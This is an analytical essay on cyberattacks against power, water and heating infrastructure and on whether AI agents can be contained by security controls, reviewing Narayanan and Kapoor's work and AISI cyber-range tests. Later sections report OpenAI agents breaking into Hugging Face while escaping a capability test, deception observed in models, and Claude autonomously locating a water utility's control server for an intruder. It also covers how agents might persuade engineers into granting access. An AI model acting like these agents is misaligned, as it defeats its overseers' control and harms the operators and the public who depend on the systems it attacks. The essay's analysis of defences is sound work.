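The 2015 attackers in Ukraine expected manual restoration and tried to obstruct it. They erased control computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations. They also set backup power supplies to switch off and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. The companies sent people to operate the substations by hand. One company said 30 of its substations had been disconnected for three hours. Idaho National Laboratory says restoration took less than four hours, while other accounts say up to six. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because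 few of the country's customers lost power, and only briefly. Repairing the control systems took longer. Two months later, CISA reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

In another attack, a transmission substation in the Kyiv region lost power at 23:53 on 17 December 2016. According to Slowik (2018), the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that power was back after just over an hour. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost load at 200 megawatts.

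The attackers may have been counting on that quick response. Their malware, known as Crashoverride or Industroyer, included a tool for disabling the protective relays that disconnect overloaded equipment. Slowik, then a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, later argued that the blackout was only the first step. In the plan he described, operators would hurry to restore power manually, and current would surge through equipment whose relays no longer worked, causing damage that might take months to repair.

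The tool failed because of errors in its code, and the malware reached fewer control systems than the attackers had intended. Slowik added that other safeguards might have protected the equipment even if the tool had worked. His reading of the attackers' aim is an inference from the code, but it suggests that operators should check the protective equipment before they reconnect anything. After the first attack, CISA had similarly advised companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation.

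Manual operation also worked on a small scale near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Intruders took over the controller of a water booster station, and the staff disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Companies often install remote connections to save labour, which makes this fallback harder to maintain. Hammer gives the example of a plant that once needed six people and now runs with two. Two people can run one pump station by hand, but may not be able to run a whole system that way for a week.

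### Tested recovery

To recover from an attack, a plant needs clean copies of its controllers' programs, spare devices, and people who have practised reinstalling both. SANS and E-ISAC recommend keeping the copies off the network and recording a digital fingerprint of each software installer, so that staff can tell whether anyone has altered it. An attacker who finds the backups can destroy or tamper with them, and one who remains in the network can repeat the attack after the repair.

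The second Polish heating plant recovered while the attackers were still in its network. They had entered at about 5:30 in the morning and, at around 7:00, stopped the controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30 the staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers stayed until about 10:10, but customers did not lose heat or electricity.

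The staff thought that contractors working on site had made a mistake. Reloading a good program still fixed the controllers, because it works whether sabotage or an engineer's mistake stopped them. But because the staff didn't know about the attack, they erased the controllers' logs in the reset and didn't look for the intruders, who could have stopped the controllers again.

Attackers increasingly try to slow recovery. In Poland they reset communication devices, changed the passwords and gave the devices unreachable network addresses, so that technicians could not log in to repair the settings. Axios' *The Big One* reports that Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that AI tools will help attackers disable backup systems as well as the main ones. Operators with few staff may already struggle to recover. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap*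 (2026) describes a British power plant that a low-effort attack shut down for four days, far longer than either blackout in Ukraine. Nozomi concludes that a few basic defences can prevent such attacks. It sells security products and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the Polish evidence also supports it.

### When several layers fail together

Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose that an attacker has to get past three layers and that each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts:

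1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that the layers share a weakness, such as the same administrator password, and that once in 1,000 attempts an attacker uses it to defeat all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that the attack gets through is now:

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

That is about one in 1,000, or a thousand times the first figure. Strengthening the individual layers barely changes it. If each layer failed only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of all of them failing independently would fall from one in a million to one in a billion, but the total would still be about one in 1,000. Halving the rate of the common cause would cut the total almost in half.

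The difference matters even more when an attacker can try many times. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% with fully independent layers and about 63% with the shared weakness. These figures are invented, and real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker who discovers a shared password will use it every time, so the true risk may be higher than calculated.

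The Polish wind and solar farms had a common cause of this kind. At each farm, a single FortiGate device provided remote access, served as the firewall and separated the parts of the network, so anyone with administrator rights on it controlled all three layers. Its login page was exposed to the internet and did not require a second authentication factor. CERT Polska adds that reusing passwords across sites was common in the industry, so one stolen account could have given access to many farms. It could not establish whether this happened, because the attackers had destroyed the logs.

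Triton exploited a different form of the same weakness, since the refinery's normal controls were linked to its safety system and both could be attacked by the same route. Layers of different kinds are harder to defeat together, because a stolen password does not turn a key switch or open a mechanical relief valve. Even so, layers that would fail independently in an accident may not do so in an attack. The intruders in Ukraine had studied how the companies would respond, so they attacked the control computers, the backup power and the telephones separately.

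### Standards and everyday practice

Existing standards already include most of these lessons. Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, operators divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them, and choose a level of protection based on the skill and resources of the attackers they expect. The US guide is SP 800-82, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 21 September 2026, NIST issued a new draft guide to securing operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes, and is taking comments until 30 November. According to Eurasia Review, the draft covers connectivity and "zero trust", the practice of checking every connection, even those from inside the network, and states that security measures must not make a plant less safe or reliable. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies abroad published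 principles for using AI in operational technology, which include human oversight and a safe way for the plant to keep working if the AI fails.

Many operators do not follow even the simplest of these rules. Hammer reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 in breach of basic federal cybersecurity requirements. Some still used default passwords, shared one login among all staff, or had left former employees' accounts open. The inspected systems may not be typical of the roughly 50,000 US community water systems, but most of those are small and have no computer department. The controller compromised at Aliquippa was connected to the internet with its factory password, widely reported to be 1111. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make.

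In Poland, some of the attacked controllers could check that new software carried a valid digital signature, but none had the feature switched on. The feature also had a flaw that would have let an attacker bypass it. The Center for AI Safety says that CISA often needs a subpoena to learn who owns a vulnerable system, and that owners fail to fix most of the problems it finds within the year. *America's Water Systems Are Still Too Exposed to Cyberattack* (Lasky, 2026) attributes the continuing security gap to technology, regulation and resources.

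Regulation has helped where there was money to pay for compliance. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, a Japanese news report, quotes Dragos chief executive Robert M. Lee as saying that US rules required power companies to protect their control systems, that the companies passed the cost on to their customers, and that protection improved across the country. Dragos sells such protection, but his account fits the contrast with small water systems, which have had weaker rules and less money.

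Hammer claims that every confirmed cyber incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility began with an elementary lapse such as a shared password or a forgotten remote login. If he is right, basic controls would have prevented most of the known attacks. Unknown attacks may be different, since skilled intruders are harder to catch. Investigators who find that an attacker used an easy way in also can't tell whether the attacker had a harder one ready.

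### Would determined attackers have done worse?

Hammer also notes that hackers have never caused a blackout of the American grid, seized control of one of the country's gas pipelines or contaminated its tap water. Someone who favours the security framing could cite this as evidence that ordinary controls work, but so many factory passwords are in use that good defence can hardly be the whole explanation. The main objection to the argument from precedent is that most attackers have held back or lacked the skill to do worse.

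Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argues in a guest essay for the Center for AI Safety that infrastructure seldom fails mainly because potential attackers hold back, not because the systems are secure. He calls the damage they could already do a "cyberattack overhang". His chief example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state operation that broke into American infrastructure networks to prepare for later disruption. US agencies reported in 2024 that the intruders had been in some of those networks for at least five years. The defenders had failed to keep them out, so the absence of damage was the intruders' choice. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that states know America would retaliate, and perhaps not only in cyberspace. He also said that a state could cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent inside such a network, and fear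 of retaliation would not prevent that.

Lee's explanation is that the necessary skill was scarce. He said that from the 1980s until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that a substation in Washington had different equipment and communications from one in Tokyo. An attacker who wanted to cause physical destruction therefore had to build a new attack for each target. Stuxnet fits this description well, since it involved a team of developers and a replica of the plant.

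The attackers' restraint can't explain the whole record, because several of them tried to do more damage than they did. The attackers in Ukraine in 2016 apparently aimed to cause damage lasting months, and Triton's makers targeted the system protecting a refinery against disaster. CERT Polska compares the Polish attacks to arson and describes them as purely destructive. But some of these attacks fell short because of mistakes in the attackers' own code, and a defender can't count on the next group making similar mistakes. The wiper that the monitoring tool stopped is much better evidence that defences work, because it had already started to run.

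Investigators can separate the explanations by comparing sites within a single attack, where the attackers and their intentions are the same. At the Polish farms, for example, the attackers tried to enter operator computers with both default and non-default passwords, but only those with default passwords were damaged. Neither restraint nor a general lack of skill explains that difference. The evidence would be stronger if CERT Polska had published the number of computers in each group. It also shows only that a password can protect a computer, not that the farm as a whole was safe. The attackers had enough access to disrupt power generation, though the farms kept generating. CERT Polska calculates that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

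Authorised break-in tests also provide evidence. A company can hire skilled testers to attack a copy of its plant without holding back. If they often reach the dangerous controls, the plant's defences against intrusion explain little of its good record. If they get in but can't cause serious harm, the safety systems and physical design are protecting the plant.

Changes over time would also help show what has kept the damage low. If it was attackers' restraint, harm should rise in wars and crises, or when attackers have less to fear from retaliation, even if their tools stay the same. If it was their limited skill, harm should rise as tools improve and equipment becomes more alike, starting with groups that already wanted to cause damage but could not. If it was mainly defence, poorly defended operators should suffer most of the harm, and well-defended ones should continue to do well as attackers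 improve.

The Polish attacks may be a sign of weakening restraint, depending on who carried them out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos, with moderate confidence, blame a different group. In 2021 a US grand jury charged three officers of Center 16 over intrusions at energy companies between 2012 and 2017. The Department of Justice said the intrusions would have let Russia disrupt the companies' systems at a time of its choosing, but described no sabotage. If CERT Polska is right, a unit that held such access for years has begun to use it. The attacks are little evidence about that unit's restraint if ESET and Dragos are right.

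There are also early signs that skill is becoming less scarce. Lee described attackers who broke into the office network of a Mexican water utility in January 2026 and used Anthropic's AI model Claude to explore it. Claude found a device connected to the water controls whose login screen required only a password, and identified it as a possible way in. AI's help is not always good. CERT Polska thinks an AI model probably wrote part of the wiper the attackers used against the Polish manufacturer. That part was meant to save time by overwriting only some of each file, but it ran more slowly than overwriting the whole file would have.

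Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported a wave of attacks on utilities in August. Since April, US agencies have also warned that Iran-affiliated attackers are altering controllers' project files and the information on operators' screens. The agencies described disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure. We would expect more attacks with limited consequences if AI were helping attackers get in while physical safeguards continued to limit the damage, but also if attackers were simply more willing to act or utilities had become better at reporting.

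Better reporting of failed attacks would make the record more useful. CERT Polska asks operators to report unexplained breakdowns as well as confirmed attacks. The second heating plant had reported its shutdown only for information, saying a contractor's error was the probable cause. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks that day.

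## The case for treating AI threats as a security problem

Engineers built the controls in power plants and refineries to deal with human intruders and equipment faults. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument that similar controls can also contain AI, including systems far more advanced than today's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They present this as a worldview and as the median outcome they expect, and give no probabilities.

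### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, so they replace it with "capability", which is what a system can do, and "power", which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A program that could plan a perfect blackout has great capability but no power over a grid it can't reach.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe in two steps. Rising capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. Blocking either step prevents the catastrophe. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can block the first step, because a capable enough system will find its way to power. They therefore work on the second through alignment, trying to give AI goals that would keep it from harming people even if it became powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will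 probably keep rising indefinitely, but they focus on the first step, keeping capable systems from gaining power. In a podcast interview quoted by irvingwb (2025), Narayanan said power depends on both the system and its environment, and "that environment is something that we control".

Treating AI threats as a security problem has a practical advantage, because an engineer can list the accounts an AI agent holds and the machines it can reach, but can't yet determine its goals with similar confidence.

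The methods come mostly from computer security and from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. Suppose a water utility lets an AI agent run its pumps. Under least privilege, the agent can change the pump speeds but has no access to the chlorine dosing. A circuit breaker, here an automatic rule, stops the agent if the water pressure leaves a set range. A fail-safe then returns the pumps to a fixed schedule. The agent can make only reversible changes, so it can write a new schedule but can't delete the old one. Engineers audit the agent before connecting it and at intervals afterwards, and monitor it in between.

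Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such measures to the extremes of trusting the AI's own judgement about safety or having a person approve every action. They expect that if a person had to approve every action, either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the product would lose out to a cheaper, less safe one. They also list newer ideas from AI research, such as having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

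The agent must not be able to change any of these limits. If the water utility's agent can edit the rule that stops it, the utility has the same problem as Natanz, where an intruder could reprogram the protection system.

### Guarding the equipment

The commenter under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* wanted people to keep control of dangerous equipment, applying the same reasoning to the last step before the harm. The commenter thought an AI would be dangerous merely by existing only if it were far more intelligent than humans or improved itself explosively fast. A friendly AI might also stop a hostile one. The argument would fail if all the AIs cooperated against humanity, but the commenter saw no reason to assume they would.

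Guarding equipment works best when the equipment is rare and easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they discuss biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that written instructions don't convey. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and the screening works the same way whether the customer got the plan from a textbook or an AI model.

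This approach works less well when the dangerous equipment is everywhere. Another reader of the same post imagined AI systems that gradually take over food production, energy and freight because they run them better than people do, and then sabotage them. None of this equipment is a weapon, and a society can't lock up its lorries and grain stores. It can restrict who or what gives them orders, and it can keep enough trained people to run them without AI, though keeping those people gets harder as automation succeeds.

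### Why a safe model is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model to refuse harmful requests is an inherently brittle way to prevent misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to obtain a password or install malware. The attacker might use AI to read an employee's public social media posts, pick out useful personal details and write a friendly, persuasive email. Marketing departments take the same steps every day. The way the criminal combines them makes them an attack, but the request to write the email doesn't reveal that combination. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers. Giving the model access to the user's private files might make the user's intentions easier to judge, but it would break the rule of least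 privilege and create a new store of data to steal.

The downstream defences they favour against phishing include email filters, browsers that block fraudulent sites, and operating systems that limit what a stolen password can do. They expect downstream defences to protect against misaligned AI too.

The phishing argument is strong when attackers divide their work into innocent-looking requests. It is weaker when a single agent carries out the whole attack, because the agent can see the whole plan. Training could teach it to refuse the plan, or to stop when its own plan starts to look like a break-in. When an agent is misaligned, no outside criminal is hiding the context from it. The case against relying on the model's training depends on the phishing argument, so it has lost some force as agents have taken on longer tasks. The case for downstream defences does not depend on that argument.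 Narayanan and Kapoor still see value in such training, which they say has made language models less harmful and slows down casual attackers.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

If safety depends mainly on what surrounds the model, governments should focus their efforts there. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means building the capacity to withstand, contain and recover from harm, whatever its source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which restricts who may build or obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

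In May 2026 they defended resilience in a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their view that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he thought its risks made it an abnormal technology, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. By their account, he concluded that this justifies extraordinary regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous.

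Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he never says which restrictions he wants, and they offer three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

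These are matters of degree, and the more of them a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They place US export controls on advanced chips fairly low on the scale, along with voluntary testing before a model's release. Licensing every new model would be near the top.

Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection to nonproliferation is that it would not last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and controlling it has still taken a treaty, decades of inspections and sometimes military force. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions could give defenders those months, but governments would have to keep tightening them to give defenders any longer.

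In the 2025 essay they add that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could expose every product built on them. They compare this with the early 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail for the same reason.

Their evidence for resilience comes from the history of computer security. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, software makers improved their products and released patches faster, and companies began paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Later, programmers developed tools that find flaws automatically, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match,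 and anyone can download them. They ended up helping defenders, who had better access to their own code and could run the tools on it first.

The history is less comforting for a water utility than for a software company, which can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of customers. If a utility's pump controller still has its factory password, a better tool for finding flaws won't help, because investigators already know about that flaw and somebody still has to change the password. Narayanan and Kapoor grant much of this. They say the earlier transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted break-in tests at under-defended places such as power grids and hospitals. They acknowledge that governments have done little of this work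 so far, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies.

Thompson's point about unexpected abilities remains a difficulty. A hospital can prepare for attacks in general, with backups and staff who know how to work without computers, but it can't fix a specific vulnerability that nobody has thought of. That is a reason to delay releasing a new model while people test it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing before release, done well, would give defenders time. The disagreement is sharper over what to do when the tests find something alarming.

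Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself. The US government had made AI companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face turned to Chinese models instead. Judging the policy would also require knowing how many attacks the limits prevented, which is hard to count.

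Resilience also has a drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading powerful AI widely because it helps defenders and prevents monopoly, though they accept that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue this part of the policy cautiously and be ready to change course. But a company can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so changing course would only affect later models. This is one of their riskier recommendations by their own standard, since they prefer reversible actions.

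### Forecasting and persuasion

The argument about power depends on people being able to keep an AI system inside the limits they set. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is much easier if AI does not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and they believe it will not. They argue that computers beat people at chess largely through speed, which matters in few other tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

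To support this, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The comparison is particularly with teams, which may have simple automated tools. They think both tasks depend so much on chance that skilled humans are already close to the best possible performance.

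About a year later, oliviahelens argued in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that events were already proving the prediction about forecasting wrong. The essay cites estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On the institute's trend line, the models would catch up by the middle of 2027.

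These figures do not yet refute the prediction, since catching up with individual superforecasters is less than clearly beating a team of them, but they suggest that the prediction could fail soon. A better test would be a contest such as the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast the same events on the site Metaculus. A high rank there would show that an AI system forecasts better than most of the people who entered, but not how it compares with a trained team that pools its judgement and uses software. Even so, repeated wins by a wide margin would make it hard to maintain that skilled humans are near the limit.

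The evidence on AI persuasion is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points.

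In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

These results don't contradict what Narayanan and Kapoor said about the limits of AI persuasion. Changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice, and people often give small sums to charity gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such evidence when they discussed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. The AI's effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to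 donate.

But the results count against the reasons behind the prediction. Elite debaters fell well short of the best possible performance in these conversations, and speed mattered a great deal. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which Hackenburg and colleagues think explains most of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor had said it was unclear how much allowance to make for human limits such as patience, but that leaves the prediction rather vague.

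The main question for AI control is whether an agent could talk an engineer into giving it access that he has orders to refuse. A direct test would pay people to guard a permission, fine them for granting it, and compare an AI with professional con artists. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much milder test. Even so, their participants were almost entirely unable to tell whether their partner was making things up, so an engineer should not rely on an agent's own account of why it needs access. The experiments also suggest that a plant could make its agents submit requests on a short form and wait for an answer. This would keep an agent from persuading by volume, though it might still argue as well as a champion debater.

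Oliviahelens's more basic objection is that always comparing AI with people who use AI makes the claim that AI can't pull ahead true by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves the human side. For years, chess players who worked with a computer were said to be stronger than the computer alone, but according to oliviahelens, the human had nothing left to add by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but attribute the human's disadvantage to speed. Oliviahelens responds with the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle. Human efforts levelled off at around 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

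An engineer who needs one AI to supervise another also has to trust the supervising AI. If it shares a flaw with the system it checks, perhaps because the same company trained both in the same way, the two can fail together. If it is simpler and better understood, it may miss what a more capable system is doing. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. That objection seems right for very capable systems, since people would need at least one AI whose goals they could rely on. But for an agent that runs pumps within fixed limits, mechanical valves and a separate pressure gauge may be enough.

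### Who decides how much power AI gets

People may also give AI power voluntarily, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be careful. They argue that a system will have to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

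They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did well, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they also discuss social media, where companies competed for attention, underemphasised safety and faced slow regulators. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that people can trace a car crash to its cause much more easily than a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. By that standard, an AI agent that causes a blackout should be corrected quickly, but one that slowly wears out a utility's equipment, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, might not be.

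The argument from trial and error is weaker if a system behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, while a bank cannot do the same with a dishonest employee.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics". That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means *AI as Normal Technology* could be right about hospitals and utilities without showing that AI in general will stay under control. Armies give machines physical power on purpose, and a general who fears losing a war may accept risks that a car company would not. Oliviahelens objects that AI is already involved in consequential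 decisions in the US military, and that AI companies racing each other have a reason to tolerate errors. The exclusion also covers military agents built to attack computer networks.

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed another gap. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before release. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. This directly affects the argument from trial and error. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, so the harm occurred during the step that was supposed to reveal a dangerous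 system before it could do any.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents are mainly a security problem. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, makes a stronger claim. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident" and that talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that OpenAI failed to protect itself adequately, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they no longer think decades-old security methods are enough. They say that as agents improve, people will be able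 to control them only by investing in better controls. In 2025 they had said that keeping control would require no technical breakthroughs. The two positions are compatible, since steady investment doesn't require a breakthrough, but the newer one depends much more on what companies decide to do.

They also think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers will appear gradually, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is somewhat encouraging, but an agent that covered its tracks well would be missing from the sample, just as fast16 was missing from the history of sabotage for two decades.

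How reassuring this evidence is depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Oliviahelens thinks nuclear war is a better comparison, because the outcome depends on many future decisions that nobody can measure in advance. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, praises their word "normal" for putting the burden of proof on those who say AI will be unlike any earlier technology. He also thinks the two rely too much on resilience and say too little about the power of the companies that own AI.

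Ohm's rule is fair for predictions about the course of history, but not for deciding whether to connect a particular system to a power grid. In ordinary safety engineering, and in the medical regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a check on careless adoption, anyone who wants to put a dangerous product into use has to show that it is safe enough. If AI is a normal technology, its developers should expect to meet the same requirement.

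## How an autonomous AI system differs from malware

Stuxnet could run for months without instructions, but people had to choose its goals and revise its plans. An AI agent can do some of that work itself. The table compares the two on six points. For each point, it lists an ordinary control that the difference weakens and one that works as well as before.

| Point of comparison | Stuxnet-type malware | AI agent | Control weakened | Control unaffected |
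|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | Developers, in advance | Possibly the agent, within a broad instruction | Protection levels based on who is likely to attack | Strong logins in front of the controllers |
| What happens when the plan fails | People have to write a new version | The agent looks for another way | Slow patching, and network barriers with overlooked gaps | One-way links, key switches, separate gauges |
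| Where it starts | Outside the plant | Outside, or inside with an account the plant gave it | Firewalls and air gaps | Safety systems the agent can't reach |
| How many attempts it can make | Few different ones | As many as its budget and the defenders allow | Barriers that only lower the odds, such as email filters | Limits on the number of attempts |
| Whether it can copy itself | Easily | With difficulty, in tests up to 2025 | Cleaning infected machines one by one | Offline backups |
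| What it needs physically | An ordinary computer | Powerful processors and usually a network connection | Suspension of the attacker's account by an AI company | Disconnecting the plant |

Much of what follows applies only to the most capable AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### Who selects the target

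Stuxnet's developers chose their target before they released the code, so it did little harm to other computers. An intruder with an AI agent may not have a target in mind. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives a fuller account of the intrusion at the Mexican water utility that Lee described. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them programs written by AI. It found no sign that the intruder had planned to attack industrial equipment or knew much about it. Within hours of gaining access to the utility's office network, Claude had on its own singled out the server that led to the water controls.

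Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. The techniques were all publicly known, and Dragos saw no new ability to attack industrial equipment. The main change was speed, since Claude took hours to write and correct tools that would normally take days or weeks.

The case undermines the IEC 62443 approach of matching protection to the expected attackers. A city water utility might reasonably have expected few attackers who understood its equipment. If an AI agent supplies that understanding, anyone who gets into the office network, for whatever reason, could then attack the plant. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably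 out of date.

The login screen blocked the password guesses regardless of who had picked the target. Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, nevertheless concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that plants need monitoring too. The Mexican case is weak evidence for this, because prevention worked. But the login relied on a single password, and the utility would have needed monitoring if one of the guesses had been right.

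Other documented AI-assisted attacks are less informative about industrial equipment. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but not on industrial plants.

### What happens when the plan fails

AISI measures how well agents cope with obstacles by running them in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude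 Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The same model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck among the office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. The newer version had the same name as the earlier one, so a utility that reviewed its defences only when a new model came out would have missed the improvement.

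Neither range had active defenders. The agents began with a foothold inside the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones remained uncertain. The industrial result also does not show whether safety valves and other physical protection in a real plant would have prevented damage.

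AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route planted for the agent to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI in December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The agents formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which Stuxnet could not do and AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

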